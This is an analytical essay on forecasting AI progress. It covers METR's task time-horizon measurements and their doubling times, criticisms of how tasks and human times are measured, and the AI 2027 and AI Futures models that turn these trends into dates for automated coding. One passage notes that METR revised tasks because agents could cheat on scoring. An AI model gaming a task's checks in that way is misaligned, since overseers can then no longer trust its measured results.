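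On tasks near its 50% horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model tried a task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if the runs were independent. Repeated runs therefore add less information than independent ones would, and success depends in large part on features of the task other than its length.

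The human times used to measure task length come from capable people who are new to the work. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a freelancer's first day on a project than to a day's work by an experienced employee.

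Whole jobs are further away still, because most of them involve other people and goals that no program can score. In the original paper, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

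METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes humans may not be a suitable measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding, and a 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of paid work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of people and tasks, and the logistic curve as a convenience that does not explain how a model's reasoning breaks down.

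### From seven months to about four

METR first published a doubling time of seven months in March 2025. In the version of the paper that includes OpenAI's o3, the estimate is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days, so the result did not depend on the choice of 50%.

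The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, and most often failed by giving up too soon. Better recovery from mistakes should matter most on long tasks, because they give a model more chances to make mistakes.

o3 already lay above the seven-month line by more than chance would easily explain. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It had added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, agents could cheat or the scoring had errors. It also moved to new testing software, which had a smaller effect on the results than the change of tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and carried over the old values for the earliest ones.

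| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The ranges are 95% intervals. For models since 2023, the new suite made the doubling time about a fifth shorter, because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

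### The shortage of long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The times for the other 26 were estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times across the whole suite are values provided by an expert because METR could not get valid measurements.

One reason is that timing people takes so much work. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and only 286 of the original 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, timing a 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of professional work and produce two usable times. Thirty such tasks would require 4,800 hours, nearly twice the human time behind the original paper. Somebody also has to invent each task, make it self-contained, and write a scoring program that accepts every good solution and cannot be gamed. METR's *February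 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones.

The shortage of long tasks matters most for the best models. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent usually fails. If the agent solves most of the longest tasks, METR can set a lower bound on its horizon but no firm upper bound. The fitted curve then crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, where a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

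METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 already had a wide interval. The central estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the interval ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR did not believe the upper figure reflected the model's real ability, but had too few long tasks to rule it out. The extra tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 reduced the upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

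Much of the improvement disappeared with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around its 12-hour estimate. The ends of that interval are about 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task suite was nearly saturated. By Cotra's count, the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra also thought the real figure might be higher, since agents had completed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

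By April, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already public but had no published horizon. METR has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is confident in, so the series is not a complete record of the strongest models.

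### The November 2026 update

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models with horizons of about a work week. The new doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (110 days) falls between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This is good evidence that fast growth continued on tasks of this kind, but weak evidence that growth has sped up again.

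METR extended the measurement largely by replacing timings of people with estimates, which make up most of the human times in the new suite. A measured week-long horizon therefore means that an agent completes about half the tasks that METR judges would take a person a week. Researchers have fewer examples to draw on when they estimate a 40-hour job than a one-hour job, and nobody has shown that their errors stay the same size as tasks get longer.

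The update also tested models on work whose quality a program cannot easily check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research. Staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI reported a similar weakness that week on work its employees assign.

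The way developers train models partly explains this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. That choice is part of what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, so the coding horizon may be a poor guide to the last parts of AI research to be automated.

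Models are improving at these tasks too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while METR had rated every model of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But a few ratings on a few tasks aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, so for now METR has a growth rate only for work that a program can check. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks that require judgment are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

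### How reliable the slope and the level are

METR has always trusted the trend more than any single horizon, because tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easier for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long, which shifts the trend line up without making it steeper.

The same holds for some errors in the human times. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis dated 29 November, tested how well the results hold up to errors in the human times. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty from having few attempts, for tasks nobody completed, and for failed attempts.

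Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Counting failed attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer, because people who give up on a task would often have needed more time than those who finish. Timing people who already know the project, instead of the newcomers METR used, would make horizons shorter because those people would work faster. Whether a measured horizon is too long or too short therefore depends partly on whose working time the forecaster is interested in.

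METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times would then be too short, by proportionally more on hard tasks than on easy ones, which could change the slope. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. If the time an ordinary professional would take is proportional to *t*^γ, where *t* is the recorded time, the real doubling time is the measured one divided by γ. For example, if the ratio of the professional's time to the recorded time grows by 20% with each tenfold increase in recorded time, γ is about 1.08, and a measured doubling time of 131 days should be 121.

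The estimated times in the newest suite could have the opposite effect. If METR's estimates were twice the true time for week-long tasks but right for shorter ones, the newest horizons would be about one doubling too high. Two years of growth at 3.6 months per doubling is 6.7 doublings. With one fewer, the doubling time would be about 4.2 months. Even an error this large would not eliminate the growth, but it could explain the whole difference between the November result and the "four months" people usually quote for the earlier trend.

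The choice of tasks affects the slope more than the treatment of human times does. Replacing the task suite in January changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened it by another third. When the original researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspected that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench had underestimated how long the easy problems take. The evidence for exponential growth on software tasks is strong, but METR's own results could support a doubling time of either three months or four and a half.

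Nguyen and Fithian questioned the more basic assumption that equal steps on the chart represent equal gains in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship bend and fitted it to METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose almost steadily over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

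Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on tasks held out of the fit better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the time of GPT-4, and the estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. They also calculated a score for each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the number of minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

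Their data stopped at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Difficulty could level off again among tasks of a week or a month, and a small improvement in AI would then produce a large jump in the horizon. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could almost stop growing while models kept improving as fast as before.

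## Turning the task-length trend into a date

The simplest way to get a date from METR's trend is to extrapolate it. Suppose agents have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and a company could do without its programmers once the horizon reached about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. The horizon would then have to grow about a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings, or 40 months.

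METR's chart plots task length against release date, so extending the trend assumes that whatever drove progress during the measurements will keep growing at the same pace. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that spending on chips and the number of researchers will grow more slowly within a few years unless AI has automated a great deal by then. The straight line also leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research and any change in how hard it is to double task length.

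The AI Futures Project would extend METR's trend for a few years, based on the rule of thumb that a trend tends to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's data start in 2019, so the rule supports extending the trend by 40 months but not by 30 years.

### Doublings that get easier or harder

Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T*, and each later doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

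*T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … + *Td*^(*n*−1) = *T*(1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum by *d* and subtracting the result from the original sum, which cancels every term except the first and last. If *d* is 1, the total is *nT*. When *d* is below 1, growth is superexponential.

If the doubling time *T* is 4 months, the task horizon grows from 2 hours to about one work-year in ten doublings, or 40 months, and to about a thousand work-years in another ten.

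| *d* | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 40 months | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 64 months | 165 months |

A forecaster who sets the required horizon a thousand times too low will predict a date only nine months too early if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but nearly 14 years too early if each takes 10% more.

When *d* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, *T* / (1 − *d*). For *d* = 0.9 that is 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by the time steady doubling would have brought it to one work-year. But a value only slightly below 1 makes little difference for a long time. With *d* = 0.99, the first ten doublings take 38 months instead of 40, and the horizon becomes infinite after 33 years.

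### The AI 2027 extension model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the forecasts published with it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), includes a "time-horizon-extension" model, which adds corrections to METR's task-length trend.

Its milestone is the superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 such agents for every human research engineer, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace the human coders at their present speed and numbers.

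The model draws each input at random from a range, works out a date, and repeats this many times. The table gives the medians, with 80% ranges in brackets. Lifland and Jurkovic count in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Required 80% horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
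| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same |
| Chance that doublings get easier, stay the same, get harder | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same |

Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last in runs where doublings get easier, and 10% more in runs where they get harder. Lifland later told AXRP that he picked 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable.

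The forecast date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's median requirement of ten years takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at a steady pace. Reaching Jurkovic's median of a month and a half takes 9.9 doublings, or 45 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the waits fall to 37 and 29 months. The two medians differ by a factor of more than 80, but the gap between the waits is then only about eight months, compared with 28 at a steady pace.

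The model then let AI speed up its own development. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make software research 8.5 times as fast, and the model raised the speed gradually towards that figure as AI improved. With Lifland's median inputs and steady doublings, the model gave a date of September 2028, about three and a half years after the starting point. Without the speed-up, the arithmetic gives more than six years.

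Much of that effect came from mistakes. If AI currently makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the model was supposed to use a speedup of 1.87 for AI halfway between the two. The code used 3.06 because it interpolated the whole multiplier instead of the part above 1. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this error shifted the model's median date by about nine months.

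The other mistake, a conceptual one, was to assume that software would keep improving twice as fast for as long as AI made research twice as fast. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that makes research a million times as fast. It would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limits, but would speed up progress enormously if brought back to the present. In May 2025, Lifland changed how the model handles diminishing returns, which alone moved its median 13 months later, more than any of his other changes that month.

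He also gave more weight to a second model in the same forecast, which estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses. It then adds time for each difficulty the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and work without a scoring program. The horizon model doesn't add time for these difficulties separately and instead accounts for them by requiring a longer horizon.

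### How long a task is long enough

The required horizon therefore represents more than the length of the longest job an AI must do. Lifland started his estimate from real work at an AI company. He thought an AI that could fairly consistently complete coding tasks that take the best people six months could probably automate large projects, though he considered task lengths from a week to 12 years plausible.

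Lifland then converted this six-month requirement to METR's scale. METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than most real work, and its human times come from capable newcomers, who are slower than a company's own experts. For both reasons, an AI's horizon would be longer on METR's tasks than inside the company, so Lifland raised the requirement to ten years. The top of his range is 1,200 years, in case the gap between METR's tasks and real work is enormous. Some of METR's scoring programs are stricter than a real employer would be, which is a reason to lower the requirement.

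Jurkovic put more weight on the fact that people fail long tasks too. METR's human testers would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes if METR measured them the way it measures AI. An AI with a horizon of that length might therefore beat people at many coding tasks. A horizon of one month could be enough to automate large parts of AI research with a little human help.

The forecaster must also choose a success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80%, partly because METR publishes figures for that rate. They required the AI to finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person, which METR does not. Because METR takes its human times only from successful attempts, they reasoned that an AI with exactly the testers' abilities would score below 50% under that requirement. But present AI's abilities are more uneven than people's. It may fail at some kinds of task however long it works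 on them, so a company replacing its coders would need a higher average success rate.

Later estimates of the task horizon needed for the less demanding Automated Coder didn't converge. In December 2025 Lifland's central estimate was 125 years and Kokotajlo's was three. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) thought that experiments and research taste, rather than coding, would limit research well before AI reached even a three-year horizon. The commenter also asked whether a three-year horizon meant that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with much less, which are different abilities.

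One reply defended long task-length requirements as a stand-in for tacit knowledge, which is what experienced employees know but nobody has written down. That explains how a requirement could be as long as 125 years, but it also means the figure can't be checked against how long coding projects take.

Better tools might lower the requirement. METR's original measurements gave agents fairly basic, general-purpose software. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that an agent could build its own tools for splitting a large project into parts and checking each one, and so complete work well beyond its measured horizon. One of the model's authors agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower requirement, but noted that METR had since tried other tools and become more confident in its results.

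### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 models in December 2025, plots task horizons against effective compute instead of release date. To convert dates to effective compute, it first simulates past progress from estimates of computing power and staff, assuming people did all the research. The simulation gives a level of effective compute for each date.

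The model extends this new trend to the required horizon and finds the effective compute at that point. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year while the horizon doubles every 4 months. Each doubling then takes a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. If the required horizon is ten doublings away, an Automated Coder needs 3.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best model, or about 2,150 times as much.

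Here *d* measures how much effective compute each doubling takes relative to the one before. Ten doublings need about 150 times today's effective compute if *d* = 0.9 and about 200,000 times if *d* = 1.1.

The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, a requirement of 2,150 times today's level is 40 months away. If growth slows to fivefold a year, the wait becomes 57 months, even with the same relation between compute and task length. A straight line fitted to task length by release date cannot represent such a slowdown.

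Effective compute also determines how much of the coding AI can do before full automation. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve. The modelers set this curve to reach 100% at the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, and they set its present level to match their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. A lower requirement therefore makes the curve steeper, so AI contributes more to research before full automation and also reaches full automation sooner.

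To combine the work of people and AI, the model uses the same kind of formula as Davidson's, with the exponent ρ at −2, so tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of coding tasks at negligible cost and all the human coders move to what remains. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as much human work as before, and with equal weights the formula gives

coding labour = [(1 − *f*) × (1 − *f*)²]^(−1/2) = (1 − *f*)^(−3/2)

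relative to people working alone. At *f* = 0.5 this is 2.8, and at *f* = 0.9 it is 32. But adding coders in parallel helps less than making each one faster, so the model takes roughly the square root, which leaves 1.7 and 5.6.

Coders also need computing power to run their experiments. In the model, a shortage of either coding labour or computing power slows research, though a company can partly make up for one with more of the other. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that unlimited coding labour would speed research up by something like 15 times. This is one of the least certain numbers in the model, with a 90% range from 2 to 201.

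The amount of research a company does is its rate of experiments multiplied by its research taste. Software efficiency then grows according to Davidson's equation, with λ set to 1. The β in that equation, which makes each further improvement harder to find, corrects the conceptual mistake in the AI 2027 model. If AI permanently doubles the amount of research, software at first improves twice as fast, but as efficiency rises, growth falls back towards its earlier rate. The modelers chose β so that the simulated past matches the real one.

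As in Davidson's model, automation and software progress speed each other up. The projection of effective compute includes this feedback, and the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

From there, the model uses improvements in AI's research taste to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. The modelers assume that the best researchers at a company get about 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher, a figure that comes mainly from surveys. In the model, AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, at a rate estimated from how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to expert human performance in other fields. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, which helps only a little, and progress speeds up as it overtakes the better ones. The time needed to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher depends heavily on how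 good AI's taste is when it finishes automating coding.

METR's Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the new model and eight in his own. With Lifland's median values, the new model dates the superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 version in which each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the last. Changes to the modeling moved the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller contribution from AI before coding is fully automated, and about one year each to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the need for experiments, and revised parameters (mostly those for the horizon trend).

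### A compute threshold from a different source

The original AI Futures Model uses the time horizon only to forecast the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, as Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, explained in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*. He added that one could set the requirement in other ways, for example with Cotra's biological anchors, and that he would have liked to do so if there had been time.

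Another member of the team tested this after a reader noticed that changing *d* also changed the time from automated coding to superintelligence. Setting *d* to 0.99 delayed the Automated Coder to January 2040, with superintelligence four years and two months later. Leaving *d* unchanged and lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months delayed the Automated Coder to December 2039, with superintelligence after the same interval. The two different assumptions about horizons had produced almost the same compute requirement, and the simulations were nearly identical from then on.

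The AI Futures Model is therefore a compute-threshold forecast that takes its threshold from METR's trend. Someone who preferred Cotra's estimate could convert it to the same units, use it as the threshold instead, and keep the rest of the model, including the projections of chips and staff, the feedback from automation, and research taste.

Using the horizon trend avoids having to estimate how many FLOP a brain is worth. Cotra had to estimate the requirement as an absolute number of FLOP, so any error in her figure for the brain carries over into her result. The horizon trend gives the requirement as a multiple of what today's models have. However, the forecaster has to decide how long a task models must be able to complete before AI research can be automated, and whether doublings get easier.

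In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues replaced the source again, this time because of those two decisions. They now prefer to set the requirement from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and they also offer a version that uses revenue. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend to the uplift they would expect from an Automated Coder. For instance, going from an uplift of 1.5 to 9 takes four doublings, because uplift minus 1 rises from 0.5 to 8.

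Uplift is closer than task length to what the forecast is about, but it is harder to measure. METR has had trouble running uplift studies because programmers no longer want to work without AI, even for an experiment.

### Should each doubling get easier?

The AI Futures Project expects superexponential growth mainly because it thinks AI should eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length. Kokotajlo treats an AI's horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. If AI is better at every length, no such point exists and the horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards or jump at some point. Lifland thinks a gradual bend is more likely than a sudden jump.

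Kokotajlo illustrated the idea with a simple model, which a reader restated in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. Let a person's performance on a task after time *t* be *h*₀ + *ht*, and an AI's be *a*₀ + *at*. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but it gains less from additional time because it is worse at planning and correcting mistakes. The person catches up when

*t* = (*a*₀ − *h*₀) / (*h* − *a*)

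and that is the AI's horizon. If the AI's head start is 10 and *h* − *a* is 0.5, the horizon is 20. Reducing *h* − *a* to 0.25 doubles the horizon to 40, and reducing it to 0.125 doubles it again. If *a* rises at a steady pace, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite when *a* reaches *h*.

The result depends on how *a* improves. If AI closed half the remaining distance to *h* every year, the horizon would double every year forever, which is ordinary exponential growth. So the model explains what an infinite horizon would mean but gives no reason to expect one soon.

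Lifland also argues that the longer tasks already are, the fewer new skills are needed for the same proportional increase in length. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, but someone who can complete a hundred-year project already knows how to plan, notice errors and change course, and needs to learn little more for a five-hundred-year project. A general improvement in correcting mistakes also helps at many points within a single long task.

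Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies similar reasoning to software tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes can keep working, so beyond some level of ability each doubling of task length should be easier than the last. The article concludes that AI is already well into this phase on such tasks. That fits the very large programs agents have completed, but it offers little evidence about research in which nobody can quickly tell whether a step was a mistake.

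The speed-up in METR's data since 2024 is weaker evidence of superexponential growth than it might seem. Kokotajlo pointed out in December 2025 that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought the more likely cause was that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, and he expected growth to slow again once they could no longer increase that spending so quickly. METR's November 2026 doubling time of about 3.6 months shows no sign of such a slowdown yet, but it is also consistent with fast, steady exponential growth.

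Lifland also suggested testing whether METR's fitted curves have flattened. If AI is getting better at long tasks in particular, its success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He didn't think this had clearly happened. He gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, but this belief barely depended on past data, so he was uneasy about using the data to choose *d*. Instead, he wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be before working out what those estimates implied. He then looked for a value of *d* that roughly matched them, giving a little weight to the past trend.

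The case for a plain exponential begins with METR's definition of a horizon, which is based on how often an AI succeeds, whether or not a person would have done better. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in a footnote that if AI continues to fail more often as tasks get longer, as people do, its horizon will stay finite even when it is better than people at every length. They added that the horizon might still become extremely long, which would give some support to superexponential growth, but not necessarily over the range that matters for their forecast.

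A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any machine is finite and so must have a finite horizon. Chess programs overtook people long ago, and their ratings have kept rising without becoming infinite. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon only means being able to do things people couldn't do in any amount of time, much as people can do things no field mouse could.

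The physicist also argued that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to replace programmers. A software engineer might spend ten years of a career writing software, so an 80% horizon of ten years would be superhuman, and one month might be enough to replace programmers. Kokotajlo accepted that steady doubling with a lower requirement was a reasonable view, and the model allows it if the user sets *d* to 1.

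This makes *d* and the required horizon hard to choose separately. When Kokotajlo switched his version of the model to steady doubling and changed nothing else, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved back five years, but he doubted that the required horizon should have stayed the same. In the example at the start of this section, an agent with a 2-hour horizon takes 26 months to reach one work-year if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With steady doubling, it reaches one work-month (160 hours) in 25 months. A forecaster who rejects superexponential growth but considers a month-long horizon sufficient would therefore arrive at almost the same date.

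## Whether the two kinds of forecast agree on dates

In 2020 the best-known compute-threshold forecast had a median around 2050. By the end of 2025, compute models with updated inputs and the AI Futures Project's horizon-based model both gave dates in roughly the first half of the 2030s for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. During 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier by several years, so the two kinds of forecast differ again, but by years rather than decades.

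In the table, "model" means the date comes straight from a calculation, and "judgment" means a forecaster adjusted the model's result to reach an overall view.

| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Median | 10th to 90th percentile | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 | Soon after 2030 to after 2100 | Model |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | 2043 | – | Model |
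| GATE | 2025 | AGI | 2034 | – | Model |
| AI 2027, horizon model | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 | – | Model |
| AI 2027, benchmark model | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | – | Model |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 | Judgment |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – | Judgment |
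| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 | – | Model |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | – | Judgment |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | – | Judgment |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | Judgment |
| AI Futures Model, Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 | Judgment |
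| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 | Judgment |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | – | Judgment |

Later accounts give different figures for the two oldest forecasts. Cotra's model had a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, while Davidson and Astral Codex Ten put it at 2053. Davidson's 2043 is the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the same model with Davidson's chosen settings, probably from a single run with his central inputs. Coincidentally, Cotra also moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022.

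The GATE date is the AI Futures Project's figure for that model with its median parameters. The earlier date for the AI 2027 horizon model assumes that each doubling of task length is easier than the last, and the later one assumes steady doublings.

### What the dates refer to

The compute models mostly forecast when AI will be able to do nearly everything, while most of the AI Futures Project's dates are for when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. The date for replacing programmers should be earlier even if the two methods agree perfectly.

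The AI Futures Project also forecasts a milestone much closer to Davidson's AGI, called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson's AGI only has to match a human professional, so TED-AI is somewhat harder to reach. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three. TED-AI would come after the Automated Coder and before superintelligence. With an Automated Coder in mid-2032, Lifland's median for TED-AI would probably fall between 2033 and 2035, although medians can't strictly be added.

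A change of milestone also hides most of the latest revision. Between August and November 2026, Kokotajlo's entry moved only from November 2027 to some time in 2027, but he now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher about a year earlier than he did in August. At that time he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues.

Adjustments for what a model leaves out can add another year or two. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress, and he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In April 2025 he had similarly preferred 2030 for the superhuman coder, although the later of the two AI 2027 models gave December 2028. After finding errors in the older model, he thought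 that adjustment had been right.

Lifland's colleagues adjust the model's output differently. Lifland and colleagues explain that in August, Halstead found the model too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. The entries for Cotra, Davidson and GATE include no such adjustment, so a strict comparison would either add one to them or remove it from Lifland's.

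The AI Futures Project also changed its assumptions about politics. Since August it has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The group's earlier supplementary notes implied that its forecasts allowed for such delays, but some authors had assumed there would be none. Part of the shift between April and August may therefore come from forecasting something slightly different. The new assumption brings the forecasts closer to the compute models, which generally leave politics out.

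Comparing only the medians also hides how far the distributions overlap. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030. In August 2026, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than transformative AI, would arrive after October 2070.

### The report card on Davidson's model

The compute forecasts moved earlier largely because effective compute had grown much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. Astral Codex Ten credits this finding to John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. The report card appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, although some of its numbers differ from those Astral Codex Ten gives.

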